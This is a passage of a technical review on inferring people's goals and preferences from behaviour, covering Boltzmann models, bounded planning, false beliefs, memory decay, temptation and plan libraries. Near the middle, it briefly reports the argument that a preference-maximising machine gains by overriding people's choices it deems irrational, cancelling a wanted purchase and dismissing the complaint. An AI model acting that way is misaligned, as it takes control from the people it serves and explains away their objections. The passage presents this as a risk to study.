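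Some tasks outside simulations also have known goals. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server wants to win the game. This assumption let them attribute poor choices of where to serve to mistaken beliefs about what would work. The approach is weaker when the observer must apply the bias to another kind of task. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so a bias measured on the tennis court may not apply in a bakery.

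### Asking people what they want

The shopper has said that they are dieting, but this is evidence of their goal only if the observer assumes something about how people's words relate to their wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, speaking is one more action in the policy, and the same planner produces it.

Such an assumption can be modest. Suppose that half of the people who want to be healthy but act on impulse would say they are dieting, compared with a tenth of those who simply want cake. If someone says they are dieting, the odds in favour of the impulsive explanation are then multiplied by five. Its probability rises from 0.38 to roughly 0.75, while the probability that the person simply wants cake falls from 0.60 to roughly 0.24. This change depends entirely on the figures of one half and one tenth, which nobody could get from watching purchases.

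People's reports of their own values also shift with details as small as the order of the questions, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out. These reports are hard to check because, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality*, researchers testing an observer on real people would have to infer those people's true preferences from their behaviour or answers. If the researchers' assumptions about either were wrong, the test would not expose the error. Asking a cook which dish they are making is much more reliable, because the cook knows the answer and seldom has a reason to misreport it.

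### Choosing situations that separate the explanations

Another approach is to change the situation. Suppose the shopper orders groceries today for delivery next week. If they leave out the cake, impulse looks like the better explanation of why they bought it in the shop. Shah and colleagues describe a similar, well-known pattern in which people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but sometimes take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. The inference still depends on people wanting much the same things from week to week, and someone could want cake today and fruit next Tuesday.

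Economists have a formal version of this problem. Rawat and Rust explain that an observer who knows how a person plans can still divide the reward along the route in different ways and predict the same behaviour. A person who walks to a bakery every day may get all their reward from the cake, or part of it from each step towards the shop. Both accounts predict the same walk, but their predictions differ if the bakery moves. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant. This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the proof assumes the observer already knows how the person chooses.

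Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, worked out which situations reveal most about how someone plans. Their measure is the expected information gain,

EIG = H(θ) − E[H(θ | data)],

where θ stands for the unknown features of the planner and H for the observer's uncertainty about them. A situation scores highly if the behaviour it produces should leave the observer much less uncertain than before.

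The task was a game with hidden payoffs arranged in a branching tree. A player pays 1 to uncover each payoff and then chooses a path from the root to the end of a branch. The simulated players looked one, two or three steps ahead and remembered the last two or five payoffs they had uncovered. The observer initially gave each of the six combinations an equal probability of about 0.17.

With a tree two levels deep, all six kinds of player behaved alike, and the probability of the true combination stayed at 0.17. It rose to an average of 0.53 with three levels, 0.72 with four and 0.78 with five. In a separate test, however, the four-level tree identified all six combinations and the five-level tree only five, while shallower trees usually gave more information per click.

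The two-level tree appears to identify one kind of player, the one with the shortest lookahead and memory, every time. This may be because the program broke the six-way tie in the same way each time. A program that always gave that answer would be right only for that kind of player, which fits the tree's overall success rate of one in six. This is a likelier explanation than the one given by Dubey and colleagues, who take the result as a sign that small trees can reveal simple strategies.

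The method separates a short planning horizon from a poor memory because the researchers knew what the players wanted and had listed every kind of player in advance. A real person may overlook payoffs for a reason not on the list. The measurements also may not carry over to other tasks, since Zhu and colleagues found that how far people reason depends on the game.

### What a model of bias can add, and how it can mislead

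If the observer does know how someone departs from rationality, those departures can help the observer infer the person's preferences. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated driver merging between two cars. A driver who plans well ahead merges the same way whether or not they care strongly about speed, so the observer learns nothing about that preference from the manoeuvre. A driver who plans only a short way ahead leaves the road to overtake if they care a great deal about speed, but merges normally if they care less.

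The observer in this test began with four equally likely preferences, an uncertainty of 1.386 in natural logarithms. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead reduced this uncertainty by 0.004, while watching one who planned three steps ahead reduced it by 0.696, about as much as ruling out two of the four preferences.

Random error can also be informative. Someone who always takes the better option will choose cake over fruit every time, whether cake is worth slightly more to them or much more. Under the Boltzmann model with beta at 1, they choose cake 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than fruit and 95% of the time if it is worth 3 more, so the rate of lapses shows how strong the preference is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems of this kind, optimal choices carry no information about what the person wants, while Boltzmann choices carry all of it. But the observer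 must know beta. A rate of 95% fits a difference of 3 with beta at 1 just as well as a difference of 1 with beta at 3, so without beta the observer cannot tell a stronger preference from more reliable choosing.

The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one of their examples, a short-sighted agent heads for a small reward nearby because the larger one is too far ahead for it to consider. An observer using the Boltzmann model infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. An observer that knew the type of bias often did better than one that assumed only noise, even when it had the strength of the bias wrong. An observer that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another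 also did better than the one that assumed only noise.

These results seem to conflict with those of Shah and colleagues, whose exact planner coped well with most biases, partly because the two studies scored inference differently. Shah and colleagues measured how well a helper would do by acting on the inferred preferences, which often requires knowing only where the best square is. Chan and colleagues measured the probability that the observer gave to the person's exact preferences, so confident errors were heavily penalised. Both studies used simulations, in which the researchers chose the true preferences and therefore knew them.

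No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model can affect the conclusion. Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an adversary can construct a tiny bias that makes the inferred reward wrong by any amount. Under further assumptions that they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. They checked their analysis with both human and simulated data.

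In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied how much error each model of behaviour can tolerate. Their results in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) were more pessimistic. For a very wide class of models, they found that the inference is not guaranteed to be sound if there is even an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy, in how much the person is assumed to discount the future, or in how the world is assumed to respond to actions.

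A small error in the observed behaviour can cause a larger one in the inferred values. With beta at 1, a person who chooses cake 99% of the time values it 4.6 more than fruit, and one who chooses it 99.9% of the time values it 6.9 more. A change of less than one percentage point in behaviour raises the inferred difference in value by half, though the person prefers cake in both cases. Such errors therefore matter less to an observer that only has to rank a few goals than to one that has to weigh cake against health on a common scale.

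### Why listed goals and prediction are easier

Goal recognition avoids much of this difficulty by starting from a short list of possible goals. If the observer assumes that the cook wants eggs, potatoes or soup, they need not consider a cook who wants nothing, or one whose goal is to make exactly the movements they make. Some ambiguity remains, because a cook who wants soup but always carries out the plan for eggs would look just like a competent cook who wants eggs.

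An observer that has seen past behaviour with known goals does not need that assumption either. If a cook took down the stockpot on three of the ten mornings when they were making eggs, the observer can put the likelihood of that action, given eggs, at about 0.3. It does not have to decide whether habit, a false belief or a private taste for the stockpot caused the action. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the observer has seen p(R) for each reward R on the list and never has to separate the planner p from R. It still assumes that the goal labels, which somebody supplied by assigning the dish or asking the cook, are correct, and that the cook will go on behaving as before.

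Prediction requires even less. A baker can decide how many cakes to bake for all three shoppers without knowing which is which. In the last row of the table from Shah and colleagues' experiment, the method that learned with neither aid did very poorly at inferring what the agent wanted, yet it was the best at predicting the optimal agent's moves, with 72.4% correct. For the short-sighted agent, it predicted 62.8% of moves correctly, compared with 56.1% for the same method with a near-optimal start. Its score for inferring what the agent wanted was 2.6% for every kind of agent, so the network may have learned to predict the moves while making little use of the reward, much like the planner that ignores what the person wants.

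Accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that an observer has understood someone's preferences. According to Rawat and Rust, a 2008 model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing. Other reward functions would have predicted those routes equally well, but could lead to different predictions about what drivers would do if the roads changed. Rawat and Rust note, however, that some predictions about changed circumstances hold whichever reward function is correct.

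A helper has to decide whether a choice reflects an unusual goal or a mistake, which a forecaster can leave open, and its decision affects how much control it takes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine which maximises what it believes a person wants will gain by overriding the person's choices whenever it considers the person less than fully rational. If it wrongly decides that the shopper is impulsive, it may cancel a cake the shopper really wanted, and it can then attribute the shopper's complaint to impulse too.

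## Choosing a model of limited rationality

A cook making soup opens the fridge, closes it empty-handed and opens it again two minutes later for carrots. The first visit may have been a slip. Or perhaps the cook had not yet planned as far as the carrots, believed they were in the vegetable basket, or saw them and then forgot. The cook may also have gone to get some cheese and resisted at the last moment. In every case the cook wants soup and behaves sensibly apart from one limitation, but what the cook is likely to do next depends on which limitation it is. A forgetful cook may well open the fridge a third time, while a cook who was wrong about the basket has no reason to.

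Watching the fridge door cannot separate a person's goals from the limits on their rationality, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave, so the recogniser's builder has to choose a model of those limits. Each model requires some prior knowledge, usually recordings of people whose goals the builder already knows.

### Random error and the choice of beta

The simplest choice is the Boltzmann model with β fitted to such recordings. Suppose a cook with an assigned dish chose between two actions 100 times, one of them a step shorter, and took the shorter one 73 times. Under the model, the odds of choosing the shorter action are exp(β), so β is ln(73/27), or about 1. The builder needs only the costs of the actions and enough recorded choices.

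*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the Boltzmann model is usually justified by the principle of maximum entropy. If an observer knows only how good a person's choices are on average, the Boltzmann distribution fits that knowledge and assumes as little as possible beyond it. This is a good argument when the observer knows nothing else, but it doesn't cover a builder who has seen the same cook make the same mistake every morning.

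A single beta can also misrepresent everyone it covers. Suppose one cook takes the shorter of two actions 95% of the time and a tired one takes it 60% of the time. Pooling their choices equally gives 77.5%, or a beta of 1.24. With that beta, an observer treats a four-step detour as evidence of about 141 to 1 against a goal, but for the tired cook it should count only about 5 to 1.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, make this objection more broadly. They argue that a model of people who give feedback to learning machines has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert can demonstrate a task that a novice can only judge, a doctor may assess a machine's advice more carefully than someone using a phone, and anyone's energy and knowledge change during a session. The paper is a position statement with a list of research questions and no experiment,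 and Lindner and El-Assady concede that simple models are still used because they keep learning tractable. Such models are also still used in goal recognition, where *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* has a single temperature parameter that plays the same role as beta.

The builder therefore has to decide whether beta belongs to a person, a task or a level of behaviour. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses separate Boltzmann terms for the strategy someone chooses and for how well they carry it out. A cook may do things in an efficient order but move clumsily, and a model with a single beta would have to treat the clumsiness as bad planning. With this method, a robot learned tasks from one to three demonstrations. Its success rate after one demonstration was 34 percentage points higher than that of methods without an explicit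 model of rationality. Those methods also lacked other parts of the system, so the figure does not show how much the separate terms contributed.

Beta can even belong to a single response. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. For each choice, another language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. Beta is then

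β = 1 / (1 + exp(k(D − t)))

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply beta falls around it. A choice that looks sound gets a beta near 1, and one that looks biased gets a beta near 0 and hardly affects the training.

To test this, Horter and colleagues took questions that tend to provoke biased answers and simulated feedback that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A small language model trained on this feedback with a fixed beta answered correctly about 1.7% of the time on the larger of two test sets. With the varying beta, it answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training.

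No fixed beta could have worked. If three labels in four prefer the biased answer, the Boltzmann model fits them best when that answer is worth ln(3)/β more than the correct one. Changing beta changes only the size of this gap, so the biased answer always has the higher value. With a separate beta for each group of labels, the correct answer has the higher value once the beta for its labels is more than three times the beta for the biased ones.

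The method depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model scored over 80 points higher than with a fixed beta. For the four kinds where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Goal recognition would make the judge's job harder, because whether a step in a kitchen is a mistake depends on the person's unknown goal, while the test questions had correct answers whatever the person wanted.

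Masters and Sardina's self-modulating beta, which depends on the whole observed history, removes the need for a judge. But however beta is set, lowering it only makes the actor less predictable and doesn't help the observer anticipate which mistake the actor will make next.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) keeps the exponential form but applies it to whole policies instead of single actions. In the ordinary Boltzmann model, errors are independent, so a cook who has taken the stockpot for eggs on nine mornings is no more likely than anyone else to take it on the tenth. In the policy model, a policy that includes this habit is somewhat less probable than a perfect one, but anyone who has the habit will repeat it. After seeing the habit a few times, the observer shifts probability to policies that contain it. In the paper's experiments, the policy model predicted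 human behaviour better than the ordinary model and could adapt to a person over short episodes. It cannot explain why the habit exists, so it offers little guidance about what the cook will do in a different kitchen.

### Planning a few steps at a time

A model of limited planning predicts specific mistakes because it describes how the actor comes to make them. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assume that the actor plans part of the way, acts on that plan and then plans again.

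The actor first draws a planning budget, the number of possible situations they will consider before they stop thinking. The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution with parameters r and q. After considering each situation, the actor carries on with probability q, and planning ends when they have felt like stopping r times. With the paper's main settings, r = 2 and q = 0.95, the average budget is 38 situations and the most likely values are 18 and 19. Very small and very large budgets are both rare.

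Within the budget, the actor explores situations that seem promising. The model adds the cost of reaching each situation to a rough estimate of the remaining cost, and the probability of exploring that situation next falls exponentially as the total rises. When the budget runs out, the actor follows the partial plan to the last situation considered. They plan again, with a new budget, when they reach the end of the plan or something unexpected happens.

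The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps hypotheses that each combine a goal with a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm extends only the plans that have run out or gone off course. It then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis.

Suppose the observer starts with ten hypotheses each for soup, potatoes and eggs, all with a weight of 1, and sees the cook fill a pot with water. All ten soup plans and five of the potato plans predicted this. The other five potato plans began with peeling, and none of the egg plans involved water. If a wrong prediction cuts a hypothesis to a twentieth of its weight, the totals are 10 for soup, 5.25 for potatoes and 0.5 for eggs. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the algorithm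 copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones. It can also try a new goal, or replan from the point where the behaviour departed from the plan, so a goal it has dropped can return.

The advantage is clearest when the actor makes a mistake they cannot undo. In one of the paper's mazes, an agent wants a blue gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses its only key on the first door without collecting the two keys it needs, and gets stuck. After that, no plan that includes the observed actions can reach the blue gem, so Ramírez and Geffner's formula would give the true goal a probability of zero. SIPS can still favour the blue gem, because its hypothetical actors can also plan their way into a dead end.

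Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS's inferences with those of eight people who watched ten paths through such mazes, six of them inefficient or failed. The correlation with the people's inferences was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for a Boltzmann model. When the agent in one path turned back to fetch a second key, the people and SIPS revised their inferences about its goal. The Boltzmann model did not, because it treats undoing a step as a fairly likely random error.

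Eight people is a small sample, and agreement with onlookers doesn't show that the inferred goals were correct. A better test used behaviour from five people, with 30 paths each. Three-quarters of the way through, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of the maze problems, which had three possible goals, and in 73% of the problems where the actor stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words.

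SIPS was not always the most accurate method on simulated actors. In a task with 20 possible attacks on a computer network, it was right 87% of the time at the same stage. A Boltzmann model was right every time, but it was given the full paths in advance, which helped determine what to compute. Without them, it could not finish computing in most of the tasks. Much of the benefit of SIPS is therefore practical, since it can work while the actor is still acting.

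The observer has to know the actor's possible actions and goals, and how the actor judges which situations are promising. In the block task, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when simulated actors used a cruder rule of thumb than the observer assumed. The researchers attribute part of the fall to the cruder rule making the actors behave almost randomly.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two kinds of mistake. At each step, the agent may temporarily confuse the goal with something similar, such as "cwoer" for "cower", or may take an action that was not in the plan. When an agent stacked the blocks C-W-O-E-R, onlookers favoured "cower" as soon as all the letters were in place, but the Boltzmann model rated "cower" and "power" equally likely until the agent had corrected the spelling.

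The extended model's inferences correlated at 0.88 with those of 18 people in the maze task and at 0.89 with those of 27 people in the word task. These figures somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the researchers adjusted each model's parameters to fit people's answers to every animation. The extra detail was unnecessary when the agent merely took a false step, and models with only action errors fitted slightly better in those cases. In the word task, the Boltzmann model did well even on planning mistakes, probably because the agent corrected them within an action or two. Limited planning is worth modelling when people pursue a bad plan for some time before they notice.

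A fixed planning depth may be too rigid. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the depth vary with the situation. Its program learns several policies that have the same reward function but different planning depths. A separate component learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. In a simulated road-crossing task with 52 people, the program predicted 64.7% of actions in episodes it was not trained on, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. For 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%.

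These are predictions of actions, not goals. A mixture of policies is also more flexible than a single policy, so it could improve on the standard method even if people's foresight did not vary as the program inferred. Still, the inferred depths were related to people's answers to questions about anxiety and impulsivity, which the program was not given.

People may also plan well but with an incomplete model of the world. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) assumes the actor attends to some objects and ignores others, and infers these attentional biases from behaviour. Its test used synthetic drivers in realistic driving scenes, so it shows that the calculation is feasible but not that it works on people.

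### A misinformed actor

In all these models, an actor who looks far enough ahead sees the world as it is. But someone with a false belief may plan perfectly and still fail. Martha Pollack studied this problem in computer users who ask for help. *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (Pollack, 1986) describes a user who wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to make it readable only by the faculty. This will not work because Tom is the system manager, and file permissions do not restrict him. A recogniser that generated plans from the true rules would never produce this plan.

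Pollack's solution was to treat a plan as a state of mind. To have a plan, a person must believe that they can carry out certain actions and that these will achieve the goal, and must intend to do them for that purpose. The beliefs need not be true. The observer can then find three different faults:

- The plan is unexecutable if the user cannot perform one of the actions, for example because the system has no faculty-only setting.
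- It is ill-formed if the actions are possible but will not achieve the goal, as in Tom's case.
- It is incoherent if the observer cannot find a belief that would explain it. Someone who wants to talk to Kathy and asks how to stand on their head would usually leave a listener baffled.

To explain an ill-formed plan, the observer has to attribute to the user a belief that the observer considers false. It starts from its own rule that restricting a file to a group keeps out everyone except the group's members and the system manager. The user may know this rule but not that Tom is the system manager, or may believe a version of the rule that lacks the exception for the manager. A helpful reply would explain Tom's job in the first case and file permissions in the second.

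The method allows only small changes to the true rules, so it cannot make every plan look sensible. If the user knows that Tom is a faculty member, neither change makes the plan sensible, and the observer should report that it does not understand. But the method has no probabilities for weighing one misconception against another, and in Pollack's examples the user states the goal outright. SPIRIT, the program that demonstrated the method, handled only a few key examples. *Ascribing Plans to Agents* (Konolige and Pollack, 1989) later added explicit arguments for preferring one attribution to another, again without assuming that the actor's plan is correct.

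An observer that only watches has to infer the goal and the beliefs together. Persiani and Hellström, in *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents in a Theory of Mind Setting*, give the example of a system that manages a building and knows that a door is locked. If someone walks towards the door without fetching the key, they may believe it is open. The algorithm samples combinations of goals and beliefs and scores each by

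exp(τ × (shortest plan − shortest plan that includes the observed actions))

where plan lengths depend on the supposed beliefs and τ is a positive constant. The score is 1 if the behaviour would be optimal for someone with that goal and those beliefs, and the algorithm gradually favours combinations with high scores.

On nine standard planning problems with four possible goals each, the algorithm chose the right goal 93% of the time when given 30% of the actions, and 94% when given 50% or 70%. The tests involved no people. The actor's beliefs were the facts in the original problem, and the researchers added random facts to the observer's initial estimate of those beliefs. The results show that the algorithm can handle an observer's uncertainty about the actor's beliefs, but not that it can recognise the misconceptions people typically have. It also found many combinations of goals and beliefs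 that made the same actions look rational, as expected, since it searches for such combinations.

Recordings of a person pursuing known goals can narrow the possibilities. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use them to learn what the person believes their actions do. For example, a cook at an unfamiliar hob may think that the second dial controls the back-left ring, when it really controls the front-left one. The observer asks the cook to heat various rings and looks for the beliefs under which the cook's choices of dial are closest to optimal. When the cook later turns the second dial with an unknown goal, the observer can infer that the cook wants to heat the back-left ring.

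One known task is not enough to work out what the cook believes about the dials. If the cook has only had to heat the back-left ring, the observer could explain every choice by assuming the cook thinks all the dials control that ring. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks. They also test restricting the effects a person can expect from an action to those that some available action really has. For example, a cook may confuse the dials but does not expect any of them to fill the sink.

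Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. The beliefs that the method recovered explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The program could use those beliefs to work out where a player was trying to go and issue the command that would take the craft there. However, the method assumes that beliefs stay the same. Once the cook has learned which dial is which, an observer that still relies on the old beliefs will heat the wrong ring.

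### Memory that decays

Some false beliefs come and go because the person once knew the truth and forgot it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models an actor who reasons correctly from an unreliable memory.

The test is a T-maze, a corridor with a room at the bottom and arms to the left and right at the top. The room contains an object, such as a ball. The actor earns a reward for going to the arm with the same object, and earns more for arriving sooner. The decay parameter θ is the probability, at each step, that a stored observation of the object turns into a blank. When θ is 0 the actor remembers everything, and when it is 1 they immediately forget what they saw.

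The actor applies Bayes' rule to the observations it still remembers, which gives it a biased belief about the object. It then chooses good actions for that belief, with some Boltzmann noise. When θ is 0.4, a single observation survives three steps with a probability of only 0.6³, or about 0.22, while at least one of four observations of the same age survives with a probability of about 0.62. A forgetful actor therefore has reason to stay and look for longer, and the simulated actors learned to do so. When θ was 0.7, they set off, forgot and went back to check. When θ was 1.0, they skipped the room and guessed.

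The actor with no memory takes a short, direct path, so a recogniser that measured efficiency by distance would detect no error. The actor at 0.7 takes unnecessary steps but is much more likely to reach the right place.

Because the observer cannot see the actor's memory, it has to infer the memory and θ together. Zhu, Katt and Kaski do this with a nested particle filter. An outer set of hypotheses contains possible values of θ, and each value has an inner set of possible memories. At every step, the algorithm:

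1. lets each memory decay at the rate set by its value of θ;
2. works out what an actor with that memory would believe;
3. calculates how likely that actor would be to do what the observer saw;
4. gives more weight to the memories, and the values of θ, that made the action likely.

Suppose the actor looks at the ball once, walks two steps and turns back, and assume that only an actor who has forgotten would do this. The probability that the actor has forgotten is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, if θ is 0.1, and 1 − 0.3², or 0.91, if θ is 0.7. The return trip therefore raises the odds that θ is 0.7 rather than 0.1 almost fivefold.

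In simulations with values of θ from 0 to 1, the average error in the estimate had fallen 90% by step 45 and 95% by step 78. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three runs through the maze. Similar values took longer to tell apart. In one example with a true value of 0.4, the observer could not at first distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because actors with either value behave much alike. The estimate also improved more slowly when the actors behaved more randomly.

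The conditions favoured the observer. The actors were simulations built on the same memory model that the observer used, and the observer was given the maze's rules, what the actor had seen, what would earn the reward and a ready-made policy for each possible θ. The results show that the strength of forgetting can be inferred from behaviour when the actor's goal and the kind of forgetting are already known. Real memory is selective, and a cook is more likely to forget the salt than the fire under the pan. The researchers say that their decay model is probably too simple for realistic actors.

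### Preferences that change up close

A person can know all the facts, remember them and still abandon a plan when something tempting comes near. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model this with hyperbolic discounting. An outcome worth u after a delay of d steps has a present value of

u / (1 + kd)

where k sets how strongly the person favours the present. The value rises steeply as the outcome gets close, so a small reward nearby can temporarily overtake a larger one further away.

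In one example, two people are looking for lunch. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes into the shop instead. An identical shop is closer to where she started, so her route is inefficient whether she prefers doughnuts or vegetarian food.

For example, suppose a doughnut is worth 6, lunch at the café is worth 13, and k is 1. The nearer doughnut shop is 5 steps from the start, the other is 6, and the café is 9.

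| Alice's position | Nearer doughnut shop | Doughnut shop on her route | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/6 = 1.00 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 | 13/10 = 1.30 |
| One step from the shop on her route | Out of her way | 6/2 = 3.00 | 13/5 = 2.60 |

At the start the café is worth the most to Alice, so she heads for it. One step from the doughnuts, she values them more than the café. Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she does not foresee this change. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her own behaviour correctly. If an 11-step route avoids the doughnut shop, it is worth 13/12, or about 1.08, to her at the start. That is more than the nearer doughnut shop is worth to her, so she takes the longer route.

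A recogniser that counts steps would misinterpret both Alice's and Beth's actions. It would infer that the doughnut had been Alice's goal all along, and it would treat Beth's detour as evidence that the café was not her goal. A recogniser that allowed goals to change would describe Alice correctly, but would not predict that the change would happen near a doughnut shop.

The observer can reverse the model to infer preferences. It considers different values for the restaurants, different strengths of discounting and noise, and both naive and sophisticated actors. It then weights each combination by how well it predicts the route. In one test, a person chose the doughnut shop in two episodes and took the long way round to the café in a third. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because temptation explained all three episodes, whereas counting choices would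 suggest a preference for doughnuts.

When 50 people saw the same episodes, 54% inferred that the person preferred the café. The researchers describe this as agreement with the model, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the result is also compatible with an even split. Neither figure would justify much confidence about what the person wants.

False belief is a serious alternative to temptation as an explanation. When people saw one of the routes without any background, they more often suggested that the person had not known about the nearer doughnut shop, had preferred the other one, or had expected a closed noodle shop to be open. Temptation became the favourite explanation in another experiment, with 120 participants who knew that the person had accurate information and who had already seen two visits to the café. An observer needs the same kinds of evidence, about what the actor knows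 and what they choose when nothing tempts them.

Real people may also fall between Alice and Beth. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) cites evidence that most people are partially naive, meaning they expect some temptation but underestimate it. In the worst case, even slight optimism can make a person's plan exponentially worse than the best one. The worst case is much milder for people who overestimate their weakness. Modelling a slightly optimistic person as fully sophisticated can therefore be a large error.

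### Matching a model to the data

Laidlaw and Dragan point out that if a model cannot explain someone's behaviour when the goal is known, it cannot recover the goal from behaviour alone. A builder should therefore first compare models on recordings with known goals, using episodes that were not used to fit them. If a more elaborate model predicts these episodes no better than a simpler model with a fitted beta, the simpler model is the better choice.

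The models can be combined, as Alanqary and colleagues did, and a real cook may well be forgetful, misinformed and short of time at once. But each added limitation lets the observer explain away more behaviour that does not fit a goal, and with enough limitations the observer can make any dish on its list look plausible.

| Sign in recordings with known goals | Model to try | What the observer needs first | Rival explanation to check |
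|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors, mostly between options of similar cost | Boltzmann model with a fitted beta | The costs of the actions | The observer has the costs wrong |
| Error rates that differ steadily between people, tasks or kinds of step | A separate beta for each | Enough recordings of each | People assign different costs to the same action |
| The same detour by the same person, again and again | A distribution over whole policies | Earlier behaviour by that person | The person likes the detour |
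| A sensible start that leads to a dead end or a long way back | Limited planning | The possible goals and actions, and how the person judges progress | The person changed goals |
| Steps that would all work if one fact were different | False belief | Several known tasks, or a list of likely misconceptions | The person has a goal that is not on the list |
| Repeated checks of something already seen, especially after a delay | Decaying memory | What the person saw, and when | The person is being careful because a mistake would be costly |
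| A switch to a tempting option nearby, or a long route that avoids it | Hyperbolic discounting | What the person knows, and what they choose without temptation | The person wanted a change, or found the first choice closed |

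## Recognising goals from how people usually behave

The cook in the earlier example took down the stockpot on three of ten mornings when making eggs. If the same recordings show the cook taking it down on nine of ten mornings when making soup, then with equal priors, seeing the stockpot taken down again gives eggs a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 0.25. The Ramírez–Geffner formula with beta at 1 gave eggs a probability of 0.03 for the same action, because its result depended only on the four wasted steps.

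A recogniser of this kind compares a person's actions with what people with each goal tend to do, rather than with what would be efficient. This replaces the rationality assumption with the assumption that people will keep behaving as they did in the recordings.

### Matching actions to stored plans

Plan libraries are the oldest version of this idea. *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* (2022) gives an example from Minecraft, a computer game in which players collect materials and make things from them. Bread takes three wheat, and the stored plan is to harvest one, gather it from the ground, and repeat this twice more. A recogniser called PANDA-Rec accepts a goal only if the observed actions match the beginning of a plan for it. If a player harvests, gathers, harvests and gathers, PANDA-Rec infers that the goal is bread. If the player harvests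 two wheat before gathering either, it finds no match and fails, although an onlooker would hardly notice the difference.

A player can gather only wheat that is already on the ground, so there are five possible orders for harvesting and gathering three wheat, and 16,796 for ten. A library can avoid listing them all by marking which steps may come in any order, but its author has to foresee which steps those are.

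Another recogniser in the comparison, Elexir-MCTS, stores plans as many overlapping pieces and adds up the weights of those that fit. If a camera misses one gathering step, other pieces can still indicate that the goal is bread. A third, RAGeR, looks for analogies between the observed actions and stored cases. None of the three was best in every condition. PANDA-Rec did well when the data included information about the actor's internal plan, and Elexir-MCTS did better without it. Someone observing people seldom has that information. Missing actions and wrong details made all three less accurate, but RAGeR's accuracy fell most slowly.

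A library can also contain plans that do not work. In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described a program that diagnosed children's subtraction mistakes by swapping correct steps for known faulty ones. A child who answers 52 − 17 with 45 has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column. If so, the same child will answer 83 − 26 with 63, which a model of random error could not predict.

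Bruno Bouchard, Sylvain Giroux and Abdenour Bouzouane proposed in 2007 that a smart home should construct possible faulty plans by combining parts of correct ones, because nobody can list every mistake a person with dementia might make in a kitchen. The same actions can then fit either a faulty plan or two correct plans carried out together. Someone who fills the kettle and then starts on the washing-up may be doing two jobs at once, or may have forgotten the tea and need a reminder.

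Each mistake added to the library also makes it harder to rule out a goal. If the library lists heating the oven as a mistake people make when frying eggs, a hot oven no longer rules out frying eggs. The builder should therefore store each mistake along with how often it happens.

### Falling back on a planner

*Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, the 2022 study that compared algorithms with people watching a robot arm, proposes a recogniser that uses a library where it can and assumes efficiency where it cannot. It gives every stored plan for a goal a score of 1 if the observed actions match it. Otherwise, it imagines the actor going from their current position to the nearest point on the stored plan and then taking the cheapest way to the goal. The score is then

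cheapest plan for the goal / (cost so far + cost of reaching the stored plan + cheapest cost from there)

The recogniser gives each goal the highest score among its plans, then divides each goal's score by the sum over all goals to get probabilities. With an empty library, the score reduces to the cost ratio of Vered, Kaminka and Biham.

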